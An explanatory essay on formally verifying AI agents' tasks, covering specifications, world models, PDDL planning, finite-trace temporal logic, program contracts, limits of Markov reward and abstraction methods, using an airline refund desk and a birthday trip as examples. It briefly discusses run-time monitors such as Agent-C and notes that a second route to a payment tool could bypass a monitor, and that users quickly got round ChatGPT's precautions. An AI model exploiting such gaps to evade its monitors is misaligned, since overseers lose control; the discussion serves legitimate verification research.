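# Turning AI tasks into symbolic forms that can be formally checked, and how far this reaches for general-purpose agents

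## What it means to make a task formally checkable

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a written requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers have applied it to compilers and small operating systems. The requirement, the system and its surroundings must all be described mathematically, because a proof can only connect mathematical statements. Proving that an AI system has done a task correctly, or will do it without harm, therefore requires first restating the task as a *symbolic abstraction*, a description in discrete symbols with fixed rules that keeps some features of the real situation and drops the rest.

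Some tasks are much easier to formalize than others. Suppose an airline's AI agent handles refunds under one rule: it may refund a ticket only after identifying the customer, and only within 24 hours of booking. That rule is already close to a formula. A request that the same agent arrange a good 70th-birthday trip for someone's mother is much harder to express as one, and it is much more like the tasks people hope to give AI agents.

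### Symbolic AI and its return

From the mid-1950s, AI researchers built programs that represented a problem in explicit, human-readable statements and solved it by logic and search. This approach is now called symbolic AI. The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote in 1955–56, proved 38 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. In the 1970s, the expert system MYCIN diagnosed blood infections with about 450 rules. A reader could inspect such rules one at a time, but specialists had to supply every rule, large collections became hard to maintain, and the programs failed on cases just outside their domain. Statistical methods gained ground from the 1990s, and after 2012 neural networks took over most of the field. A neural network learns its behaviour from data and stores it as numbers rather than as rules that a checker could read.

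Symbolic checking has since come back, often as a way to constrain a learned system. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs it can call to read a record or issue a payment. These calls are discrete and structured even if the computation behind them is not. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C that translates rules about the order of actions into logic and tests each proposed call against them before it runs. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a tool that checks the graph of steps a developer has laid out for an agent before deployment, in under a second even for graphs of 5,000 nodes. Agent-C's rules only have to detect forbidden calls, a far smaller job than the diagnosis MYCIN's rules had to perform, because the language model does the rest of the task.

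### The parts of a formal check

The process begins with an *intention*, which is whatever the people concerned want. At the refund desk, the airline wants to repay customers who change their minds quickly, and not to repay impostors. A *specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes or behaviours are acceptable, in a language whose grammar and meaning follow fixed rules. To write one for the desk, treat everything that the agent does as a numbered list of events. The specification is then that, for every event *i* that refunds a ticket *t*:

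- some earlier event *j* < *i* identified the customer who owns *t*; and
- time(*i*) − booked(*t*) ≤ 24 hours.

A *world model* is a mathematical description of the situation a system acts in and the possible effects of its actions. The desk's model needs only a table of customers, tickets and booking times, a clock, and a rule for how each tool call changes the table. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates airline and shop desks of this kind to test language-model agents. Deterministic Python functions make every database change, so the same call on the same records always has the same result.

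The *system* is the thing being checked, which here is the agent or sometimes only a *plan*, a sequence of actions. The *verifier* is a procedure that decides whether the system or plan meets the specification relative to the world model, or that checks a proof that it does. Such a proof is one kind of *certificate*, an object that is hard to find but that a small trusted program can check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) also builds its proposal for quantitative safety guarantees on a world model, a specification and a verifier. The verifier does not examine the real world, where a person does or does not get the money back.

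Let *R* be the set of all runs that the world model allows when the system acts in it, and let *A* be the set of runs acceptable under the specification. The system meets the specification, relative to the model, exactly when *R* ⊆ *A*, meaning that every possible run is acceptable. A verifier is *sound* if it accepts only when *R* ⊆ *A*, and *complete* if it accepts whenever *R* ⊆ *A*.

A verifier can trivially be sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything. When safety is at stake, engineers usually give up some completeness to keep soundness. Agent-C, for example, uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. Kamath and colleagues give the solver two minutes, and their algorithm allows a call only if the solver returns "satisfiable". If the solver runs out of time, the call is blocked, even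 though it may have been harmless.

A desk that never refunds anybody would satisfy the refund specification, because the specification forbids wrong refunds but does not require right ones. A proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote down, so an agent can provably obey the rules and still fail to do the job. Kamath and colleagues report that on ordinary airline tasks, agents under Agent-C obeyed the formal rules 100% of the time, both with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and with GPT-5 (frontier models of 2025), but completed the customer's task within the rules only about 43% of the time. Agent-C did not cause the low completion rate, since the same models managed 42% and 38% without it.

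### Proof and testing

A proof covers every run that the model allows, even if there are infinitely many, whereas testing covers only the runs that somebody tried. Dijkstra's well-known remark in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) is that tests can reveal bugs but can never establish that none remain. According to *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, he allowed an exception in the same work for functions with finitely many inputs, where trying them all is a proof. The refund rule by itself comes down to two yes-or-no conditions, so four tests settle whether a function combines them correctly. But a customer can type anything to a conversational agent, for as long as they like, so nobody can try every conversation.

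Dalrymple and colleagues use this point to criticize the usual way of validating AI models, which is to test them. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways round its precautions within a day of release. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that testing can support an estimate of the failure rate. If a driverless car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, though only in similar conditions. (The conventional 95% bound is looser, about three per million.) If human drivers become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them, the estimate no longer applies.

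Testing has one advantage over proof. A test runs the actual system, so it can expose a mistake that nobody thought to model, while a proof covers every case within the model but nothing outside it.

### The refund desk and the birthday trip

The refund rule is nearly a formal specification already, because almost everything in it exists as a database field or a tool call. The exception is "identifying" the customer. The shop policy in *τ-bench* does this by e-mail address, or by name and postcode, so anyone who knows a customer's e-mail address counts as that customer.

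Yao and colleagues wanted each task to have exactly one correct final database, so that a program could grade the agent by comparing records. They wrote instructions for a simulated customer, ran an agent, looked for ambiguities in the results, and rewrote the instructions until they could find no more. They ran each shop task more than 40 times. If an instruction left out the preferred payment method, for instance, the customer could answer differently from one run to the next, and more than one final database could be correct. They could fill such gaps because they were inventing the customer. They acknowledge that the comparison still misses some violations, such as when an agent reaches the correct final database without first getting the explicit confirmation that the policy requires.

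Some requirements for a mother's birthday trip are easy to formalise: the flights connect, the total stays under budget, and the name on the ticket matches the passport. But she is a real person, and a plan could pass all of those checks and still send her on a walking holiday three months after a knee operation, or to the city where her marriage ended. Such facts can be added to the specification once somebody thinks of them, but nobody can tell when the list is complete. Some requirements do not exist yet, because the person who asked may discover what they meant by "good" only when they see the options. It is also unsettled what the agent may do to plan the trip, such as whether it may call her friends to ask what she would like, at the risk of spoiling a surprise.

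An *open-ended task* here is one for which nobody can list beforehand all the relevant facts, all the permitted means or the full standard of success. Yao and colleagues also call their tasks open-ended, but they mean that the requests and conversations vary; each task still has one correct database. A *general-purpose agent* is an AI system that people expect to take on whatever task they give it, in settings that nobody has fixed in advance. Its tasks need not be open-ended, so the same agent may staff the refund desk and plan the trip.

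Generality makes verification harder, even when the user's request is precise. Srivastava and Fainekos, in *Safety Beyond Verification*, write about "taskable" systems, which try to achieve whatever their user has in mind. Ordinary verification depends on designers who know what the product is for. The designer of a taskable system does not know the user's goals, and so can verify in advance only the properties that should hold across every task, such as a limit on a robot's speed. A hospital robot needs that limit, but it could stay within it and still take critical medication to the wrong room. Srivastava and Fainekos want systems to acquire the missing safety properties from users after deployment, which they present as an open research problem. This would shift part of the work of specification onto people with no training in it.

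### Four links that can fail

A formal check ensures that people get what they want only if four conditions hold: the specification matches their intention, the model matches the world, the proof is valid for the model, and the deployed system matches what was proved. Any one of these can fail even when the other three hold.

A formal specification can differ from what was intended by as little as one word. One shop policy that Kamath and colleagues enforce allows a refund only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Their formula tests whether the method is the original one or has "gift_card" in its identifier, but it has no condition for "existing". They call the translation faithful. In *τ-bench* the omission probably does no harm, because the software rejects payment methods that are not in the customer's profile. Without that check, the agent could send money to a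 stranger's gift card and still satisfy the formula.

A deeper problem is whose intention counts. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) imagines a request passed down a hierarchy. The people want peace, the president takes that to mean a strong defence, the defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between a two-volt and a four-volt signal. The program can be exactly what the technician intended and still not be what the people wanted. The birthday trip has a shorter chain, from the mother to her child to the agent. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, traces virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements.

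Smith's main concern is the link between world and model. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, a possibility the designers had not foreseen. The people who assessed the warning held off responding, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. Nobody had proved the system correct, but Smith argues that a proof would not have helped, because it would have compared the program with a model that left out the moon. He wrote that logicians had a precise theory of how programs relate to models, but no theory of how models relate to the world. At the refund desk, a similar problem might be a booking time that records when the payment cleared, not when the customer bought the ticket. A model must also specify everything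 that an action leaves unchanged, a difficulty known as the frame problem.

Mathematics can do most to secure the link from model to proof. That link fails if the verifier has a bug and accepts something false, if the proof establishes a slightly different theorem from the one people wanted, or if the search for a proof never ends. Program size used to be the main obstacle. Smith put the state of the art in 1985 at programs of up to several hundred lines, when the planned American missile shield would have needed an estimated ten million. Faster and easier proof removes that obstacle but does not strengthen the other links. Leveson, again as quoted by egdaylight, concludes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

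Finally, a proof is about a program's text or a graph, but what acts is a running machine. Dijkstra already devoted a section to the validity of proofs and the validity of implementations. Smith mentions another early-warning system, in which a faulty chip put random digits into the count of Soviet missiles. No theorem about the software would have prevented that. With a software agent, the gap between the proof and the running system may have a more ordinary cause, such as a developer editing the workflow after the check or leaving a second route to the payment tool that bypasses the monitor. The tool in *Agentproof* narrows this gap by extracting its graph automatically from the code of four common agent frameworks, but the paper still recommends guardrails at run time.

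## Languages for stating a task in symbols

The numbered-list version of the refund rule uses a makeshift notation, but a program that checks plans or proofs needs a language with a fixed grammar. Computer scientists have several, and depending on the language, a task is a final state to reach, a pattern that a whole run must fit, a relation between a program's input and output, or a number to maximise. The refund desk can be described in all of them, but a requirement that takes one line in one language may be impossible to write in another.

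### Planning languages

*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a problem solver for a robot that moved between places and pushed boxes. Its world model was a set of logical statements, such as AT(box1, a) for "box 1 is at place a". An *operator* described one thing the robot could do. It had a name, a precondition that had to hold beforehand, and effects, which were the statements to add and delete. For example, moving from *a* to *b* deletes "the robot is at *a*" and adds "the robot is at *b*".

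This format handles the frame problem with little extra work. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed a separate axiom stating that objects stay put when the robot moves, and after each move it might have to prove again that a given box was still in its place. Nilsson and Fikes instead assumed that whatever an operator does not mention stays the same.

Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) kept that assumption in *PDDL*, which defines the Planning Domain Definition Language. They wrote the language so that entrants to a planning competition could all work on the same problems. They wanted it to express only the "physics" of a domain, meaning which actions are possible and what they do, with no advice about which to choose. In one example, someone wants a briefcase and a dictionary at the office but a paycheck at home, and the paycheck is in the briefcase. Moving the briefcase also moves its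 contents, so a correct plan has to take the paycheck out first. A planner can work this out only because the action's definition includes that side effect.

Here is the refund desk in PDDL. Names that begin with a question mark are variables that stand for any object of the given type.

```
(:action ask-details
  :parameters (?c - customer)
  :effect (have-details ?c))

(:action identify
  :parameters (?c - customer)
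  :precondition (have-details ?c)
  :effect (identified ?c))

(:action refund
  :parameters (?c - customer ?t - ticket)
  :precondition (and (owns ?c ?t) (identified ?c)
                     (recent ?t) (valid ?t))
  :effect (and (refunded ?t) (not (valid ?t))))
```

A customer, Ana, has a ticket, T1. The starting facts are that she owns it, that it is valid and that she booked it recently; everything else is false. The goal is (refunded T1), and this plan reaches it:

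1. ask-details(Ana)
2. identify(Ana)
3. refund(Ana, T1)

Step 1 has no precondition and adds the fact that the agent has Ana's details. Step 2 requires that fact and adds (identified Ana), the fact that she is identified. Step 3, the refund, has four preconditions. Three have held since the start and step 2 makes the fourth true, so the refund can go ahead. Without step 2 the plan fails, because nothing else makes (identified Ana) true.

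One of this model's two faults is that (recent T1) never expires. No action mentions it, so it stays true even if Ana takes two days to find her booking details. The STRIPS assumption works well for boxes, which stay put when nobody pushes them, but badly for anything that changes by itself.

The other fault is that the model encodes the airline's rule about when a refund is allowed as a precondition, which should state when an action is possible. Suppose the real payment tool pays out whether or not the agent has identified anyone. The model is still useful for planning, because a planner that uses it will never propose a wrongful refund. But a verifier that uses it will wrongly conclude that no agent can make one, because the model leaves out the runs in which the agent pays without identifying anyone. A model for checking agents should therefore describe the tool's real behaviour in the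 precondition and state the rule separately.

The goal cannot express the rule, because a PDDL goal of this kind describes only the final state. If the agent pays Ana first and identifies her afterwards, the final state is the same as if it had followed the rule. PDDL 3.0 added constraints on the whole sequence of states, and according to *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, these are based on temporal logic.

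### Temporal logic

Amir Pnueli introduced *linear temporal logic* (LTL) to computer science in 1977. An LTL formula is true or false of a *trace*, which is a sequence of moments together with the basic facts that hold at each. Its main operators are:

- **G φ** ("always"): φ holds now and at every later moment.
- **F φ** ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later moment.
- **φ U ψ** ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later moment, and φ holds at every moment before that.

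The grammar in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) has only four operators, "until", "next", "not" and "and", and the other operators are shorthand for combinations of these. F φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates *true* U φ, where U is "until", and G φ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬F¬φ, since φ always holds if it never fails.

Traces in LTL are infinite, which suits an operating system but not a conversation with a customer, which ends. In 2013, De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* studied LTLf, the version for runs that end. The formulas look the same, but "eventually" means "before the run is over". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines safety for a language-model agent's plan this way, because a plan is a finite sequence of actions.

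The rule "no refund until the customer is identified" should be written identify R ¬refund, where R is the "release" operator. *Time to Reason* (2026) defines φ R ψ to mean that ψ holds up to and including the moment when φ first holds, or throughout the run if φ never does. The more obvious formula, ¬refund U identify, is wrong because "until" (U) requires its second condition to come true at some point, as *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (2023) makes explicit. Under that formula, the agent would break the refund rule if a customer asked about baggage and left without being identified. The table compares the two formulas, and the separate requirement that a refund eventually happens, on three short runs.

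| Run | ¬refund U identify | identify R ¬refund | F refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask, identify, refund | true | true | true |
| ask, refund, identify | false | false | true |
| baggage question, answer | false | true | false |

LTLf has no variables for customers or tickets, so the full specification needs one formula for each ticket *t* and its owner *c*:

(identify_c R ¬refund_t) ∧ G(refund_t → recent_t)

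The second half covers the 24-hour limit. LTLf measures time in events, not hours, so ordinary code has to compare the clock with the booking time and set recent_t to true or false at each event. Unlike the fact of the same name in the planning model, recent_t can become false once 24 hours have passed.

Some versions of the logic also have operators for the past. With "once", meaning "now or earlier", the rule becomes G(refund → once identify), which is closer to how a manager would put it. "Since" can express the stricter rule that the customer has identified herself and has not logged out since.

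De Giacomo and Vardi showed that LTLf is less expressive than it first appears. For example, no LTLf formula can require an event to happen an even number of times, although this is easy to check by counting. They also proposed a more expressive extension that requires essentially no extra computation.

### Safety and liveness

The airline wants its agent never to pay the wrong person, and also to pay the right ones. The first requirement is a *safety property*, which rules out some bad event. A run that violates it does so at a definite point, and nothing later can repair the violation. The second is a *liveness property*, which requires something good to happen eventually, so any unfinished run can still continue in a way that satisfies it. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines liveness and proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and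 a liveness property.

For example, the mistaken formula for the refund rule, ¬refund U identify, is equivalent to (identify R ¬refund) ∧ F identify, since the desk handles one event at a time. The first part is the safety rule the airline wanted, and the second is a liveness requirement unintentionally added by the word "until".

The refund rule does not require that every request eventually get an answer, either a refund or a refusal. Customers care about this liveness requirement, which could be written as G(request → F answer).

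The difference between safety and liveness matters to anyone who monitors an agent at work. A recording that stops at the offending event is enough to prove that the agent broke a safety rule. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) states this formally: a finite prefix can show the violation. But no recording of an unfinished run can prove that a liveness requirement has failed, because the required event might still happen. Organisations usually deal with this by setting a deadline. "Answer within seven days" is a safety property, because the violation is final once seven days have passed without an answer.

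### Program contracts

The payment tool is a program, and programmers usually specify a program by relating its state before it runs to its state afterwards. In the notation Tony Hoare introduced in 1969, {P} C {Q} means that if the precondition P holds when program C starts, then the postcondition Q holds when it finishes.

It is easy to write a postcondition that is too weak. For a sorting program, the natural choice is that the output is in order. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-written code, includes a test of this kind, which runs a sorting function on thousands of random lists and checks that no element is larger than the next. A function that always returns the empty list passes, because an empty list has no elements out of order. That function would fail one of the essay's hand-written examples, that [1, 3, 2] should become [1, 2, 3], though the essay presents the test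 as an improvement on trying a few such examples.

A correct postcondition also requires every value to occur as many times in the output as in the input. Requiring only "the same values" is still too weak, since a program could then turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. Even sorting, which is about the simplest task that programmers specify, takes two attempts to specify correctly. The essay argues that a complete specification of a messy real application is often longer and harder to write than the program.

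A contract for the refund tool might be:

- **Precondition:** *c* owns *t*; *c* is identified; time now − booked(*t*) ≤ 24 hours; *t* is valid.
- **Program:** refund(*c*, *t*).
- **Postcondition:** *t* is refunded and no longer valid; the balance of *c* has risen by the price of *t*; no other record has changed.

The final clause rules out changes to other bookings, which the STRIPS assumption would rule out by default. If the programmer omits the clause, a tool that refunds Ana and also deletes every other booking still meets the contract.

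"Precondition" means something different in a contract than in PDDL. In a planning model, an action cannot happen if its precondition is false. A program can still run when the precondition in its contract is false, but the contract then places no requirement on the result. If the agent calls the tool for a customer it has not identified, the tool may issue the refund without breaking its contract, because the agent was responsible for checking. An airline that does not trust its agent needs a contract with no precondition and a postcondition that the tool refunds the ticket if the conditions hold and otherwise changes nothing.

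As usually read, the contract also places no requirement on a program that never finishes. Termination is a liveness property, and programmers prove it separately.

### Reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a task through a *reward*, a number the agent receives after each action. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that maximizes the total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Many researchers have assumed that every goal can be expressed as a Markov reward, an idea known as the reward hypothesis.

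In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the idea by first defining a task without reward. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, a complete or partial ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths the agent might take. For each kind, they proved that there are tasks in some environments that no Markov reward can express. One example is to walk across a grid always in the same direction, no matter which, when the state records only the agent's position.

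A smaller example has the structure of exclusive-or ("one or the other, but not both"). Suppose the desk has two chances to pay an approved refund, once at the counter and once in an evening batch, and the state records only which of the two it is. Each time, the agent either pays or waits. The airline wants it to pay exactly once and does not mind when. Let p₁ and w₁ be the rewards for paying and waiting at the counter, and p₂ and w₂ the rewards in the evening. The four policies earn:

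- pay, then wait: p₁ + w₂
- wait, then pay: w₁ + p₂
- pay twice: p₁ + p₂
- never pay: w₁ + w₂

The two acceptable totals add up to p₁ + p₂ + w₁ + w₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the sums would differ, so no choice of rewards works. Discounting the evening rewards does not change this, since it multiplies p₂ and w₂ by the same factor.

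Relaxing the task to "pay at most once" does not help much either. For paying twice to earn the least, waiting must earn more than paying both at the counter (w₁ > p₁) and in the evening (w₂ > p₂). In this environment, any reward that meets both conditions also makes the agent prefer never paying to every other option.

The problem goes away if the state also records whether the refund has been paid, because a designer can then reward the first payment and penalise the second. The result of Abel and colleagues therefore depends on the state description as well as the reward, and a designer who sees the problem can often fix it. Rewards that depend on the whole history would also work, but they are hard to learn from because the number of possible histories grows quickly. A designer can also use several reward signals at once, such as one to encourage at least one payment and another to encourage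 at most one. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that several signals together can characterise every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

Abel and colleagues also checked whether such tasks are rare. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and almost always found that no reward could express some of the sets. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward for a finite environment or reports that none exists. But even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. This is a problem for a general-purpose agent, whose designer does not know where people will use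 it.

Some researchers write the task in temporal logic and derive the reward from the formula. Delgrange (2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that must eventually deliver a package while always avoiding collisions, in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*. He notes, however, that learning from goals written in linear temporal logic is intractable in general.

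### Which symbols a robot needs

In all these languages, a person has to choose the vocabulary, such as deciding that the refund desk needs a predicate for "identified" but none for the customer's mood. In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) asked whether a robot could work out its own vocabulary, and found that the robot's skills determine which symbols it needs.

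They imagine a robot that must fetch a key and open a lock. It might operate on a small grid, on a huge grid, or in a real room that it perceives through cameras and joint sensors. If it already has reliable skills for approaching the key and the lock, picking up the key, and using it, then four yes-or-no facts are enough for planning in all three cases, because the skills handle the remaining detail. The facts are whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open.

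Konidaris and colleagues define a symbol as a name for a test that the robot can run on its current state, and equally for the set of states that pass. "At the table" names every arrangement of the world in which the robot counts as being at the table. Each skill *o* has a set of states I(*o*) in which the robot can start it. To find out whether a plan is certain to work, the robot proceeds as follows:

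1. Take the set Z of states in which it might begin, and check that Z ⊆ I(o₁), so that the first skill can start from any of them.
2. Compute Z₁, the set of all states in which the first skill might leave it.
3. Check that Z₁ ⊆ I(o₂), and continue in the same way to the end of the plan.

The goal counts as one more skill, which the robot can "start" only in a goal state.

A plan passes the check only if every state in which one action can end is a state from which the next action works. If "go to the cupboard" can leave the robot up to 50 cm away, and "open the door" works only from within 30 cm, the check correctly rejects the plan, even though it will sometimes succeed.

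The robot therefore needs a symbol for the starting conditions of each skill, and a way to compute symbolically where each skill can lead. Konidaris and colleagues prove that this is sufficient to judge any plan made of those skills. It is also necessary, because a plan is certain to work if and only if every state the robot could be in before each skill meets that skill's starting conditions, so any correct method must express those conditions. For plans that only probably succeed, they replace sets of states with probability distributions. They also built a physical robot that learned its symbols from its own sensor data. One symbol meant that a cupboard door was open, which the robot needed to know before it could pick up a bottle inside.

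The proof does not guarantee a small vocabulary. A skill whose results vary irregularly with the starting state might need an unlimited number of symbols. Konidaris and colleagues avoid this by concentrating on skills that reliably reach a subgoal, or that change a few things and leave the rest unchanged. *Learning Portable Representations* identifies another weakness, that the learned symbols do not generalise beyond the current task. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) reverses the order by learning symbols from demonstrations and then using them to learn the skills.

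A vocabulary that is sufficient for one set of skills may be insufficient for a larger one. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) concludes that adding new high-level skills must result in a new representation. If the robot with the key learns to force the lock with a crowbar, its four facts no longer suffice, because none of them records where the crowbar is. Likewise, a software agent that can only search for flights doesn't need to know the local time at a friend's house, but it does once it can make phone calls. People keep giving general-purpose agents new tools, so the agents' vocabulary can't be fixed permanently.

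### The birthday trip

Parts of the birthday trip fit these languages well. The competition overview *PDDL2.1* describes how Maria Fox and Derek Long extended PDDL for the 2002 planning competition with usable numerical variables and actions that take time. A budget is then a condition such as (<= (total-cost) 2000), and arriving before the birthday is a comparison between two dates. "Don't ring her friends until I've agreed" has the same form as the refund rule, agree R ¬ring. Dantas and colleagues report that language models still often get the meaning wrong when they translate such requests into PDDL. A careful person can write them correctly.

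PDDL can express "She will enjoy it" as (enjoys mother), which its grammar accepts just as it accepts (refunded T1). But a plan can reach that goal only if some action has it as an effect, and whoever writes the model must decide which action does. If the writer assigns that effect to booking a hotel with a sea view, then in the model such a booking is enough for her to enjoy it, and a verifier will confirm that the plan succeeds.

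A symbol, as Konidaris and colleagues define it, needs a test, and nobody has a test for her enjoyment that works before the trip, so the person writing the specification has to use a stand-in. The hotel's average rating is easy to get, but it reflects other guests' opinions. A list of places she has said she would like to see is better, though she may have said so twenty years ago. The closest measure is her own score out of ten when she gets home, but it arrives too late to help choose the plan, and she may inflate it to be polite to her child.

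A reward function would have to score each of these on a common scale. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier paper on how hard it is to choose a sensible penalty for scuffing a wall. Here the child would have to decide how large a saving on the flights would make up for spoiling the surprise.

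## What an abstraction keeps and what it loses

A symbol saves work because it can describe many different situations. At the refund desk, "recent" describes both a ticket Ana booked a minute ago and one she booked 23 hours ago. Mathematically, an abstraction is a map *h* from concrete states, which contain all the detail of the original description, to a smaller set of abstract states. If h(s₁) = h(s₂), the abstraction *merges* s₁ and s₂, and any conclusion that depends only on the abstract state must be the same for both.

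Without merging, a verifier soon has too many states to check. A system with two four-valued variables and one yes-or-no variable has 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states, and every further yes-or-no variable doubles the number. A chip with 500 one-bit memory cells has up to 2⁵⁰⁰ states, more than any computer could list.

### Extra behaviour and missing behaviour

An abstract model needs transitions as well as states. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2003), abstract state *a* can change into *b* if at least one concrete state in *a* can change into at least one in *b*. Suppose the concrete state is a ticket's age in minutes, and the abstraction merges ages up to 1,440 minutes into "recent" and higher ages into "old". A ticket aged 5 minutes becomes one aged 6, so "recent" can be followed by "recent". A ticket aged 1,440 minutes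 becomes one aged 1,441, so "recent" can also be followed by "old".

This rule produces an *over-approximation*, a model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. Let *R* be the real runs, written in abstract states, let *R̂* be the runs of the abstract model, and let *A* be the acceptable runs. The rule guarantees that *R* ⊆ *R̂*. If a verifier proves that *R̂* ⊆ *A*, then *R* ⊆ *A*, so the real system is safe too.

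If the verifier finds an unacceptable run in *R̂*, however, that run may be a false alarm that does not exist in reality. If Ana booked an hour ago and the whole conversation takes three minutes, her ticket cannot become old in that time, but the abstract model still contains a run in which it does so just before the refund. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If an abstraction merges green and yellow into "go", then "go" can follow "go" forever, and the verifier cannot use the model to prove that the light always turns red again.

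A model can also have the opposite fault and leave out real behaviour. In the planning model of the refund desk, "recent" never expires, so a verifier using that model would accept a refund two days after booking. Testing also leaves out real behaviour, which is why *Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2008) classes debugging as unsound.

| The model allows | If the verifier finds no violation | If the verifier finds a violation |
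|---|---|---|
| every real run, and perhaps others | the system has none | it may be a false alarm |
| only real runs, but perhaps not all | the system may still have one | it is real |

A hand-written model can easily add some runs and omit others, and then neither result carries over to the real system. (The literature is confusing here: Clarke and colleagues call false alarms "false negatives", while Cousot calls them "false positives".)

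Even with a true over-approximation, only claims about *every* run carry over to the real system. "Some customer can get a refund" may hold in the model because of a run that never happens in reality. For the same reason, a designer who models an agent should allow for anything the environment might do, but should not assume the agent's actions have effects they may not have. Cousot adds that a model can be right for safety properties and wrong for liveness properties. For example, a model of the desk might contain every sequence of events that can occur but rest on the assumption that the payment service always replies. Proofs that the agent never pays the wrong person would still hold, but a proof that every customer eventually gets an answer would not hold if the service hangs.

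Engineers can over-approximate a clock or a database, though whether anyone could do so for people or a society is in dispute.

### Abstract interpretation

In 1977, Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced *abstract interpretation*, a general theory of how to reason about a program through approximate descriptions of its states. Cousot and Cousot (2014), in *Abstract Interpretation*, list uses that range from type inference to proofs that programs terminate. The theory pairs two maps:

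- The abstraction map α takes a set of concrete states and returns the most precise available description that covers all of them.
- The concretisation map γ takes a description and returns every concrete state that fits it.

The two maps must form a Galois connection, which means that for any set *X* of concrete states and any description *a*, the description α(*X*) is at least as precise as *a* exactly when *X* ⊆ γ(*a*). It follows that *X* ⊆ γ(α(*X*)), so abstracting a set and then concretising the result never removes a state, but may add some.

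Each operation *f* in the program also needs an abstract version *f*#. This version is sound when applying *f* to any state in γ(*a*) gives a state in γ(*f*#(*a*)).

For example, suppose the integer *x* is either −2 or 2, the program computes *x* × *x*, and we can describe values only as intervals.

1. The smallest interval that covers both values is [−2, 2], so α({−2, 2}) = [−2, 2].
2. Concretising gives γ([−2, 2]) = {−2, −1, 0, 1, 2}, which includes three values that *x* never has.
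3. To multiply two intervals, the analyser multiplies their endpoints in every combination and keeps the smallest and largest products. Here these are −4 and 4, so the result is [−4, 4].

The real result is always 4, so "the result is positive" is true. The analyser cannot prove this, because [−4, 4] contains zero and negative numbers.

The interval analysis in this example loses information in two places. First, interval multiplication treats the factors as independent, although they are the same number. A special rule for squares would fix this and give [0, 4], which proves that the result is not negative. Second, the interval [−2, 2] contains 0, so even with that rule the analysis can't prove that the result is positive. Analysing *x* = −2 and *x* = 2 separately gives exactly [4, 4] in each case, but the number of cases can double with every variable treated this way. Recording only whether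 *x* is zero takes less computation. It gives much less information about the size of *x* than the interval does, but it proves the claim when combined with the rule that the square of a nonzero number is positive.

Loops can also keep the analysis from finishing. If a program starts *x* at 0 and keeps adding 1, the interval grows from [0, 0] to [0, 1] to [0, 2] and so on without end. The Cousots' solution, *widening*, replaces the growing bound with infinity, so the analysis ends with [0, ∞). This may discard a limit that mattered, such as 100 if the loop stops there. A further pass, *narrowing*, can sometimes recover the limit.

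No method can remove every such compromise, because program correctness is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program. Cousot concludes that any automatic tool must run forever, miss errors or raise false alarms on some programs. He also reports that industrial tools have achieved few or no false alarms on specific families of programs and properties, where the designers could choose suitable descriptions in advance.

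### Refinement guided by counterexamples

If nobody knows which details matter, a tool can start with few and add more when a false alarm shows that they are needed. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, first described the method:

1. Build a coarse abstract model that over-approximates the system.
2. Check the model against the specification. If it has no violation, neither does the system, and the procedure stops.
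3. Otherwise, take the violating run and try to replay it in the concrete model. If the replay succeeds, report a real error and stop.
4. If the replay gets stuck, split the abstract state where that happened, and return to step 2.

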